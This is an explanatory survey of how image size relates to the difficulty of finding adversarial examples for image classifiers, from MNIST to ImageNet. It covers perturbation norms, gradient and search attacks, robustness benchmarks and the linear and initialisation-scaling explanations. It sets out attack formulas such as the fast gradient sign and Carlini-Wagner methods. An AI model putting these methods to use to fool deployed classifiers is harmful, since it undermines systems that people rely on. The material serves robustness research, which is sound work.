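# Image size and the difficulty of finding adversarial examples, from MNIST to ImageNet

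## Images as vectors, perturbation budgets and what "easier to find" means

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes such as "cat" or "truck", gives the wrong answer. The best-known cases are pictures, and a person usually notices no difference between the original and the changed version. Researchers often say that adversarial examples are easier to find for large colour photographs than for the small grey digits of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, but it is unsettled whether image size is the reason. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as images grew, but left open whether this is due to the geometry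 of large inputs or the design of neural networks.

The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the photograph's colour values up or down by the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet, a neural network that classifies photographs, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples: Opportunities and Challenges* (2018). *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) points out that in many such images the change is too small to alter any pixel as a monitor displays it.

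The term "adversarial example" dates from December 2013, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) described the effect in image classifiers. The paper also reported that a change computed for one network could mislead a second network trained on different pictures. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces the older practice of deliberately tricking classifiers to 2004, when researchers altered the text of e-mails to get them past spam filters. A spammer may rewrite a whole message, but the 2013 result was surprising because very small changes to an image were enough.

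### From picture to vector

A classifier receives a digital image as a list of numbers. A grey picture $h$ pixels high and $w$ pixels wide has one brightness value per pixel, or $hw$ values in all. A colour picture has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, or $3hw$ in all. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale every value to lie between 0 and 1, and the figures below use the same scale. The list is a vector $x$, a point in a space with one axis for each value. The input dimension, $n$, is the number of values in the list.

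Three datasets recur throughout the literature:

- MNIST has grey digits of 28 by 28 pixels in ten classes, so $n = 784$.
- CIFAR-10 has colour pictures of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels, also in ten classes, so $n = 3 \times 32 \times 32 = 3{,}072$.
- ImageNet has colour photographs in 1,000 classes. The originals vary in size, and networks differ in the size they accept, but 224 by 224 pixels is a common choice and gives $n = 150{,}528$.

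An ImageNet input at that size has 192 times as many numbers as an MNIST digit. It also differs in colour, subject matter and number of classes. MNIST pixel values are close to binary, roughly "ink" or "no ink", as Goodfellow and colleagues remark, while photographs have many intermediate shades. A comparison of the three datasets changes all of these factors at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of $n$.

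A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one or more for each class. A decision boundary is a surface where the classifier's output switches from one class to another. An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, also a vector of $n$ numbers, to an image $x$. The result is an adversarial example if $\delta$ is small, $x + \delta$ lies on the wrong side of a decision boundary, and every value in $x + \delta$ is still between 0 and 1.

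### Measuring a perturbation

Four measures are commonly used to decide whether a perturbation is small. As an example, suppose a grey image has four pixels with values (0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4). One attacker adds 0.4 to the first pixel only. Another changes all four pixels by 0.2, moving three up and one down.

| Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L-infinity | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
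| (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

L0 is the number of pixels that change. L2 is the straight-line length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the second row, L2 is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.2^2} = 0.4$. L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. The mean squared error, or MSE, is the squared L2 length divided by $n$, which for the same row is $0.16/4 = 0.04$.

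The two perturbations are equal in L2 and MSE, but the first is smaller in L0 and the second is smaller in L-infinity. A perturbation budget is the largest perturbation an attack may use, in a stated measure, so which attacks are allowed depends on the measure. Only the first perturbation fits a budget of one pixel, and only the second fits an L-infinity budget of 0.3.

For colour images, Carlini and Wagner measure L0 by counting changed pixels, so a pixel counts once however many of its three colour values change. The largest possible L0 for a CIFAR-10 image is therefore 1,024, a third of its input dimension.

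L2 length and MSE rank perturbations identically when $n$ is fixed, but they can rank them differently when $n$ varies. A perturbation of L2 length 1 has an MSE of about 0.0013 on MNIST and about 0.0000066 on ImageNet, because the same squared length is averaged over 192 times as many values. If a study reports that a smaller MSE is enough for larger images, the L2 length required may have fallen, stayed the same or grown.

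None of these measures matches human eyesight, and Carlini and Wagner do not claim otherwise. In one extreme case, they made Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, give wrong answers by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which nobody can see. Shifting every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 1/255, the size of a lowest-bit change, has an L2 length of about 1.5. That is larger than the length of 1.0 for turning one MNIST pixel from black to white, which anyone can see.

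### Kinds of attack

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack has to produce one chosen wrong class, such as "gibbon". The targeted attack needs at least as large a perturbation as the untargeted one, since every targeted success is also an untargeted success. How much larger depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest wrong class, the hardest, and one picked at random. Trying every target was impractical with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they sampled 100.

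Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A gradient attack reads from the model's internals how the output responds to each input value. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient of the cost function $J$, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, with respect to the image. For every value in the image the gradient gives the direction in which a small change makes the error larger. The attacker then moves every value by the same amount $\epsilon$ in its harmful direction:

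$$\delta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $y$ for the correct class. One pass backwards through the network supplies all $n$ directions together, and the resulting perturbation uses the whole L-infinity budget on practically every value. Projected gradient descent, the stronger method that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, takes many smaller steps of this kind and pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. They used 40 steps of 0.01 each to attack MNIST digits.

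A search-based attack has no access to the network's internals. The attacker submits a candidate image, looks at the output and uses it to choose the next candidate. Each submission is a query, and the attacker may have to pay for queries or stay within a limit. Evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidates and breeds from the better ones, is an attack of this kind. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction in its taxonomy between "white-box" and "black-box" attacks. Its black-box category is somewhat wider because it also includes transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute network and hopes they work on the real one.

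### Three meanings of "easier to find"

Adversarial examples can be "easier to find" for one dataset than for another in the sense that a smaller perturbation is enough to change the model's answer. To test this, an attacker looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the answer for each image, then summarises the results over many images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the smallest MSE limit within which the attack succeeds on at least 90% of the images.

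"Easier to find" can also mean that more attacks succeed within a fixed perturbation budget. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that end up misclassified. Researchers normally count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, since the others need no attack. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. If a model classifies 95% of clean images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 60% of those, its robust accuracy is $0.95 \times 0.40 = 38\%$.

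Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models, that nobody can compute this exactly in general. They run a fixed sequence of four attacks, three gradient-based and one search-based, and try each attack only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might break more images. Similarly, a lower attack success rate on one dataset than on another may reflect a weaker attack.

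Finally, "easier" can mean that an attack needs fewer queries to the model. This matters for search-based attacks, which may need many queries to find an adversarial example even when one exists very close to the image.

These meanings can rank two models differently, even under a single measure of distance. Suppose the nearest adversarial example is at an L2 distance of 0.09 for 80% of images on one model, and at 0.01 for 20% of images on a second model. For the remaining images, it is much farther away on both models. At a budget of 0.10, the attacker succeeds on 80% of images against the first model and 20% against the second. At a budget of 0.05, the attacker succeeds on 0% and 20%. The first model fails on more images at the larger budget, but much smaller perturbations are enough to cause the second model's failures. Serban and colleagues describe this contrast as adversarial frequency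 against adversarial severity. They give more weight to frequency, arguing that a model with a low frequency is robust most of the time.

Query counts can diverge further. An attacker who knows nothing about the model and nudges one value at a time needs 784 queries to try each value of an MNIST digit once, and 150,528 for an ImageNet photograph. The photograph might lie much nearer to a decision boundary than the digit and still take far more queries to attack. Practical searches use fewer queries, but distance alone doesn't determine how many.

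### Converting an L-infinity budget into an L2 length

Most published success rates come from L-infinity budgets, which hide the input dimension. If no value may change by more than $\epsilon$, then each of the $n$ squared changes is at most $\epsilon^2$, so

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2} \le \sqrt{n\epsilon^2} = \epsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

The perturbation reaches this limit when every value changes by the full $\epsilon$. This is always possible for budgets up to 0.5, because each value can move by $\epsilon$ in at least one direction and stay between 0 and 1. The largest MSE is $\epsilon^2$, whatever the dimension.

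The usual perturbation budgets are 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Mądry and colleagues used the first two, and Croce and colleagues use the third in their ranking.

| Dataset | $n$ | $\sqrt{n}$ | L-infinity budget | Greatest L2 length | Greatest MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 1.7 | 0.00098 |
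| ImageNet | 150,528 | 388 | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 | 6.1 | 0.00025 |

MNIST attackers have the largest budget on every measure, but the order of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet depends on the measure. The ImageNet L-infinity budget of 4/255 is half that of CIFAR-10. However, an ImageNet picture is seven times as wide and seven times as high, which multiplies $\sqrt{n}$ by seven, so the greatest L2 length the budget allows is three and a half times as large.

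According to Croce and colleagues, these budgets were meant to ensure that a picture's true class stays the same after any change within the budget. They were not chosen to make the datasets comparable. MNIST can have a large budget because a digit stays readable when its ink turns somewhat grey. But Mądry and colleagues point out that with a budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could get right. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that CIFAR-10's smaller budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detection programs pick out nearly all the altered images. It also argues that results at such low resolution do not carry over well to larger pictures.

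Budgets can also differ in what they allow within one dataset. For CIFAR-10, RobustBench has separate rankings for L-infinity, with a budget of 8/255, and L2, with a budget of 0.5. An L2 perturbation of 0.5 spread evenly over all 3,072 values changes each by about 0.009, less than a third of the L-infinity budget. The same L2 budget also allows a change of 0.5 to a single value, about sixteen times the L-infinity budget.

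## How attacks fare on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Among networks trained without any defence against attack, MNIST networks take a larger perturbation to fool than CIFAR-10 or ImageNet networks, whether the perturbation is measured by L2, L-infinity or MSE. Whether CIFAR-10 or ImageNet networks take the larger perturbation depends on the measure, the network and the attack.

### Ordinary networks

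Carlini and Wagner attacked all three datasets with the same gradient method in 2016. For a chosen wrong class $t$, their L2 attack looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; 0\Big)$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$. The term $f$ is positive while any other class outscores $t$, and falls to zero once $t$ draws level. The constant $c$ sets how much weight the wrong answer gets against the length of the perturbation. If $c$ is too small the attack fails, and if it is too large the perturbation comes out longer than necessary, so the attack repeats the whole minimisation for different values of $c$ and looks for the smallest that works. Carlini and Wagner wrote separate versions for L0 and L-infinity.

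"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested attacks on all three datasets. Its MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks had four convolutional layers each and classified 99.5% and 80% of clean test images correctly. For ImageNet it used Inception v3, which takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 values. When the attack aimed for the easiest wrong class, the average L2 length of the perturbation was 1.36 on MNIST, 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 therefore needed the shortest perturbations, even though ImageNet inputs had 87 times as many values as CIFAR-10 inputs.

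In L-infinity, the distances fall as images grow, from 0.13 on MNIST to 0.0092 on CIFAR-10 and 0.004 on ImageNet. In an 8-bit image, these are changes of about 33 steps, a little over two steps and one step per pixel value. One step is the smallest change possible in a valid image, so the true distance to the decision boundary on ImageNet may be smaller than the reported figure.

The order of the datasets changes again under L0, which counts changed pixels, with 8.5 on MNIST, 5.9 on CIFAR-10 and 48 on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner warn that results from different models are not directly comparable, and use this case as their example. The ImageNet attack changes more pixels than the MNIST attack, but an ImageNet image has 114 times as many pixels, so the share changed is about 0.05%, compared with about 1.1% on MNIST.

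*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison with a faster attack. At each step, the attack moves along the gradient, then rescales the perturbation to a set length. It shortens that length by 5% if the last image fooled the network and lengthens it by 5% if not. With 1,000 steps per image, the median L2 length of the perturbation in an untargeted attack was 1.43 on MNIST, 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on ImageNet. The networks were similar to Carlini and Wagner's, and the three datasets rank in the same order as in their results.

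A different ImageNet network changes that order. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) reports the same median L2 length, 0.09, for a CIFAR-10 network and for ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier. If ResNet-50 receives its usual 224 by 224 pixels, the MSE on ImageNet is 49 times smaller than on CIFAR-10.

The strength of the attack also matters more on ImageNet. On ResNet-50, the original DeepFool attack needed a median perturbation length of 0.31 and Carlini and Wagner's needed 0.21, while an improved version of DeepFool needed only 0.09. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack was much closer to the best result, at 0.12 against 0.09. Rony and colleagues found the same pattern when they cut the Carlini–Wagner attack to 100 steps in total, divided among four values of $c$. The median rose from 0.40 to 1.34 on ImageNet, but only from 0.145 to 0.154 on CIFAR-10. The median on MNIST was 1.74 under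 the same limit, so the shortened attack makes ImageNet networks look nearly as hard to fool as MNIST networks.

Success rates can be even more misleading. When Carlini and Wagner used the fast gradient sign method for targeted attacks, with no limit on the perturbation, it reached a randomly chosen target class in 42% of attempts on MNIST, 51% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. Their own attack succeeded every time on all three datasets, so the 2% figure reflects the weakness of a one-step attack rather than a lack of targeted adversarial examples.

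Aiming for a specific wrong class increases the required perturbation by the largest factor on ImageNet. For the hardest wrong class, Rony and colleagues needed perturbations with an average L2 length of 2.53 on MNIST, 0.41 on CIFAR-10 and 1.22 on ImageNet, which are 1.8, 2.7 and 3.4 times their untargeted averages. ImageNet has far more wrong classes, so its hardest target is likely to be further from the correct class, even in a sample of 100.

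### Networks trained to resist attack

Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples generated while it learns, can greatly increase the size of the perturbation needed. In *Revisiting DeepFool*, it raises the median perturbation for ResNet-50 from 0.09 to 0.80, a larger gap than any between the ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks above. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports similar gains in L-infinity, from 0.066 to 0.326 on MNIST and from 0.006 to 0.024 on CIFAR-10.

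In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at the L-infinity budget of 8/255, and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Its developers trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 model scores 44.04% on the same test, and an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy scores 0.0%. These robust accuracies are upper bounds, because a stronger attack can lower them. One model scores 75.28% under the standard sequence of four attacks but 73.10% under a stronger one. On ImageNet, the best robust accuracy in mid-2024 was just under 60%, at a budget of 4/255.

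The MNIST figures come from other, older sources. Rony and colleagues trained a model that kept 87.2% accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.5, compared with 40.8% for an ordinary network. Some of the perturbations that fooled it made the digit look like a different one to humans, such as a 0 that became a 6. For L-infinity, *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) reports a median distance of 0.33 for a robust MNIST model that researchers commonly use as a test case, so more than half of the images survived the attacks at the usual budget of 0.3.

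In the table below, "change per value" is the square root of the MSE, which equals the L2 length divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The rows for ordinary networks give the perturbation size needed, while those for robust networks give a perturbation budget and the accuracy under attacks within it. Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity and L2 figures come from separate attacks.

| Dataset | Network and result | L-infinity | L2 | Change per value | Source |
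|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary, mean distance | 0.13 | 1.36 | 0.049 | Carlini and Wagner |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary, mean distance | 0.0092 | 0.17 | 0.0031 | Carlini and Wagner |
| ImageNet (299 × 299) | ordinary, mean distance | 0.004 | 0.32 | 0.0006 | Carlini and Wagner |
| MNIST | ordinary, median distance | not measured | 1.43 | 0.051 | Rony and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary, median distance | not measured | 0.13 | 0.0024 | Rony and colleagues |
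| ImageNet (299 × 299) | ordinary, median distance | not measured | 0.32 | 0.0006 | Rony and colleagues |
| MNIST | robust, 87.2% correct | no separate limit | up to 1.5 | up to 0.054 | Rony and colleagues |
| MNIST | robust, over 50% correct | 0.3 | up to 8.4 | up to 0.3 | *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* |
| CIFAR-10 | robust, 73.7% correct | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | up to 1.7 | up to 0.031 | RobustBench |
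| ImageNet (224 × 224) | robust, just under 60% correct | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 | up to 6.1 | up to 0.016 | best result, mid-2024 |

The ImageNet budget is smaller in L-infinity and larger in L2, so the lower robust accuracy on ImageNet does not mean that larger images are harder to defend at an equal budget.

The choice of budget also affects the models trained with it. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* reports a median distance of 0.032 for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, just above its training budget of 0.031. The MNIST median of 0.33 is likewise just above the budget of 0.3. Part of the tenfold gap between these robust models therefore comes from the researchers' choice of budget. That choice can't explain the whole gap, because ordinary networks, which have no training budget, show a gap of about the same size.

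A model that resists attacks under one distance measure may not resist them under another. Another robust MNIST model in the same comparison had a median L-infinity distance of 0.40 but a median L2 distance of only 0.79, little more than half the figure for the ordinary MNIST networks in the table. Even under a single measure, rankings depend on the perturbation budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, varied the budget away from RobustBench's reference values and found that 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking under L2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under L-infinity. They recommend plotting robust accuracy against perturbation size instead of reporting it at a single budget.

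### Pan and Zufelt's comparison of five datasets

Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied which properties of a dataset matter. They added two datasets to the usual three: Fashion-MNIST (grey pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST) and CIFAR-100 (colour pictures the same size as CIFAR-10's, but in 100 classes). They resized the images in each dataset, trained networks on the resized images, and ran four gradient attacks: the fast gradient sign method, two iterated versions of it, and DeepFool. The L-infinity budgets were 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255.

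| Dataset | Image sides tried (pixels) | Network | Clean accuracy at original size | Most robust side without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14, 28, 56 | two convolutional layers | 98.39% | 14 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14, 28, 56 | two convolutional layers | 91.20% | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16, 32, 64 | ResNet-18 | 94.77% | similar to CIFAR-100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16, 32, 64 | ResNet-18 | 74.57% | 32 |
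| ImageNet | 56, 112, 224 | ResNet-18 | 70.12% | no clear trend |

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the smallest images were the most robust, with one exception. On CIFAR-100, the original size was the most robust. Pan and Zufelt suggest that shrinking the images to 16 by 16 removed details the network needed to tell 100 similar classes apart, while enlarging them gave the attacker more pixels to change. On ImageNet, the attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 3.1% at every size, too low for any trend to show.

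The evidence on size has two weaknesses. The CIFAR-10 networks for resized images did not exceed 65% accuracy when trained from scratch, so Pan and Zufelt started them from the weights of the 32-by-32 network, and they suspect that the resulting networks were poorly suited to the new sizes. The L-infinity budgets also stayed fixed as the images grew, so larger images faced larger perturbations in L2. Later experiments that vary only resolution address this problem more directly.

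The pattern became more complicated when Pan and Zufelt added a defence, either JPEG compression or total variance minimisation, that smooths an image before it reaches the network. With either defence, larger images tended to be more robust at small budgets, because smoothing removed useful detail from the small ones. For 14-by-14 digits at budgets up to 8/255, total variance minimisation reduced accuracy more than the attack did. At large budgets, accuracy fell faster on large images, and in some combinations the smallest images were again the most robust.

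Contrast had a clearer effect. Pan and Zufelt halved and doubled the contrast of each dataset and retrained the networks. On MNIST, clean accuracy hardly changed, going from 97.97% at half contrast to 98.34% at normal contrast and 98.44% at double. But under attack at 2/255 with no defence, the half-contrast network was 7 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the others. Under the fast gradient sign method at 16/255, the gap reached 33 points.

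One proposed explanation for why higher contrast improves robustness is that sharper edges make the classes easier to recognise. A simpler one is that halving the contrast halves the difference in pixel values between a 3 and an 8, so a budget of 2/255 covers twice the fraction of the distance between them. Doubling the contrast improved robustness by only 2 to 4 points over the normal setting, perhaps because digits are already nearly black and white, so their contrast can't increase much. Very high contrast sometimes reduced robustness at the largest budget. On undefended ImageNet networks, accuracy under attack was below 5% at every contrast setting, so the effect of contrast there remains unknown.

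### What else differs between the datasets

Of the three main datasets, MNIST is the only one in greyscale, and it has the strongest contrast, the simplest subject matter and the fewest values per image. Its L2 results also differ from those of the other two. Any of these properties could be responsible, and Pan and Zufelt's experiment shows that contrast alone can change robust accuracy greatly at a fixed $n$. Colour cannot explain differences between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, since both are in colour.

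The networks differ between datasets, as well as the images. *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (2019), for example, uses a classifier with two convolutional layers on MNIST, a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. Its pixel values range from 0 to 1 on MNIST and from 0 to 255 on the other two, so a comparison of raw L2 distances between MNIST and either of the others would be off by a factor of 255.

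Some of CIFAR-10's apparent weakness relative to ImageNet may come from how researchers chose the images. Carlini and Wagner, and later Rony and colleagues, attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they attacked only correctly classified images. Their CIFAR-10 networks misclassified 15% to 20% of clean images. If those images were counted as needing little or no perturbation, they lowered the average perturbation reported for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10.

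The number of classes also matters. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images both have 3,072 values, but on RobustBench the same training method and type of network reach a robust accuracy of 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.66% on CIFAR-100. The fall in clean accuracy, from 93.25% to 75.22%, explains only part of this drop. Of the images that each network classifies correctly before the attack, about 76% are still classified correctly after it on CIFAR-10, and about 57% on CIFAR-100.

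## First explanation: many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the earliest explanation in which image size plays a direct role. They argue that neural networks respond to their inputs in a nearly linear way, so many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in the output. A larger image has more pixel values to change, so the total effect can be larger even if no single change is visible.

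### The linear argument

The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses a class according to the sign of the total score:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b.$$

To raise the score as far as an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$ allows, the attacker takes a fast gradient sign step, which here moves each value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, so that every term pushes the same way. (To lower the score, the attacker does the opposite.) The score then moves by

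$$\epsilon\,(|w_1| + \dots + |w_n|) = \epsilon \|w\|_1 = \epsilon m n,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and $m$ is their average size. The budget stays the same as $n$ grows, but the shift in the score does not. With a budget of 0.01, no value of an ImageNet photograph moves by more than 1% of its range, yet the score moves as far as if 1,505 values of average weight had gone from 0 to 1.

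Random noise of the same size has much less effect. If each value moves up or down by $\epsilon$ with equal probability, the terms mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and the typical shift is $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, where $\|w\|_2$ is the L2 length of the weight vector. If all the weights have the same size $m$, this is $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, so the adversarial shift is $\sqrt{n}$ times the random one.

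| Dataset | $n$ | Adversarial shift, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | Typical random shift, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7.8$m$ | 0.28$m$ | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 30.7$m$ | 0.55$m$ | 55 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1,505$m$ | 3.9$m$ | 388 |

The ratio is largest when all the weights are equal, and it is 1 when the classifier uses only one input value, however large the image is. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows that the ratio is about $0.8\sqrt{n}$ when the weight vector points in a random direction, which gives 22, 44 and 310 for the three datasets. For perturbations measured in L2, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that random noise must be about $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to change a linear classifier's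 output.

The square-root rule also works well for at least one deep network. Franceschi and colleagues measured how large uniform random noise had to be before 1.5% of random draws changed the classifier's answer. For a linear MNIST classifier, the noise's L-infinity size was close to $0.41\sqrt{n}$ times the adversarial distance, or about 11 times. For VGG-19, an ImageNet network, the formula with the same constant gives about 160 times, which was also close to the measured values.

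Goodfellow and colleagues' own evidence that networks are nearly linear is less direct. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive signals unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Designers like them because nearly linear networks are easy to train. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit along the fast gradient sign direction, the network's class scores changed in straight-line segments. Training with random noise also gave little protection against adversarial examples. A network trained on digits with random changes of 0.25 to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary network and 17.9% for one trained on adversarial examples.

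However, the ratio compares two kinds of perturbation on the same classifier. A ratio of 388 could mean that a very small adversarial change fools the classifier, or that the classifier tolerates a lot of noise. The ratio can explain why ImageNet networks are easier to fool than MNIST networks only if the adversarial distance itself shrinks as $n$ grows.

### The clean score can grow too

For a linear classifier, the smallest L-infinity budget that reaches the decision boundary is

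$$\epsilon^* = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_1}.$$

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the denominator grows with the image because the attacker has more values to change. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the numerator, the score of the clean image, can grow just as fast. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as the image grows, the classifier also has more evidence to add up, so $w \cdot x$ grows in proportion to $n$ too and the ratio stays the same.

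They tested this by training linear classifiers to separate 3s from 7s in MNIST, once at 28 by 28 pixels and once at 200 by 200, with a little random noise added to both sets. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To make them misclassify 99% of the test digits, the perturbations needed an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The L2 length grew almost sevenfold, but $\sqrt{n}$ grew by about as much, so the change per value stayed nearly the same, at 0.16 for the small images and 0.155 for the large ones. The perturbations were as visible on the large digits as on the small ones.

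In a second example, Tanay and Griffin built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The images are 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight the pixels in the right half equally. An attacker can add up changes to 5,000 pixels, but each change has to be about 0.5 to reach the decision boundary. That turns the right half grey, so a person couldn't name the image's class either.

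They also point out that the perturbations that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are easy to see and resemble an average 3 minus an average 7, while the one that fooled GoogLeNet on the panda photograph looks like noise. Enlarging the digits didn't make their perturbations less visible, so the linear argument, which relies on image size, doesn't explain this difference.

The objection depends on the weights keeping their distribution as $n$ grows. If they shrink, or if they have little to do with the image, the clean score may grow more slowly than the attacker's total. A neural network meets both conditions before training.

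### Networks before training

Engineers usually start a ReLU network with random weights that have mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron. This keeps signals from growing or fading through the layers. A neuron connected to all $n$ input values therefore has weights of size roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, note that Goodfellow and colleagues did not account for this scaling. With $m$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the attacker's shift $\epsilon m n$ grows as $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$.

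With random weights, the clean score $w \cdot x$ is a sum of $n$ terms with random signs, each of size about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so its typical size stays constant as $n$ grows. The budget $\epsilon^*$ therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend this from one neuron to deep networks by looking at the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$, another name for the cost function. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by about $\nabla_x \mathcal{L} \cdot \delta$. Under an L-infinity budget, each value can contribute at most $\epsilon$ times the size of its own derivative, so the largest possible increase is

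$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \nabla_x \mathcal{L} \cdot \delta = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}\right| = \epsilon \|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|_1.$$

This is why the effect of an L-infinity attack depends on the L1 norm of the gradient. By the same reasoning, the effect of an L2 attack depends on the L2 norm of the gradient.

Their theorem is that at standard initialisation

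$$\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|_1 \propto \sqrt{n}, \qquad \|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|_2 \text{ does not depend on } n,$$

for any ReLU network made of fully connected and convolutional layers, whatever their number and width. It assumes that weights in different layers are independent, that weights within a neuron are uncorrelated, and that each ReLU blocks half its inputs regardless of the weights. It also assumes that the connections are symmetric, so that every input value reaches the output through the same mix of paths. Convolutional networks satisfy this except near the edges of the image.

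The proof counts paths through the network:

1. The derivative of an output score with respect to one input value is a sum over all the paths between them. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if a ReLU along it is blocking.
2. Squaring the sum and averaging over the random weights removes the products of different paths, because the weights are uncorrelated and have a mean of zero.
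3. In what remains, each neuron on a path contributes its weight variance, $2/d$, times the probability of one half that its ReLU is open, where $d$ is its number of inputs. The product is $1/d$.
4. Now imagine a random walk that starts at the output and moves backwards, choosing each incoming connection with equal probability. The product of the $1/d$ factors along a path is the probability that the walk takes that path. The walk always ends at some input value, so the probabilities add up to 1, and by symmetry each of the $n$ input values gets a share of $1/n$.
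5. Each squared derivative therefore averages $1/n$, and each derivative has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The absolute values of $n$ such derivatives add up to about $\sqrt{n}$, while their squares add up to about 1.

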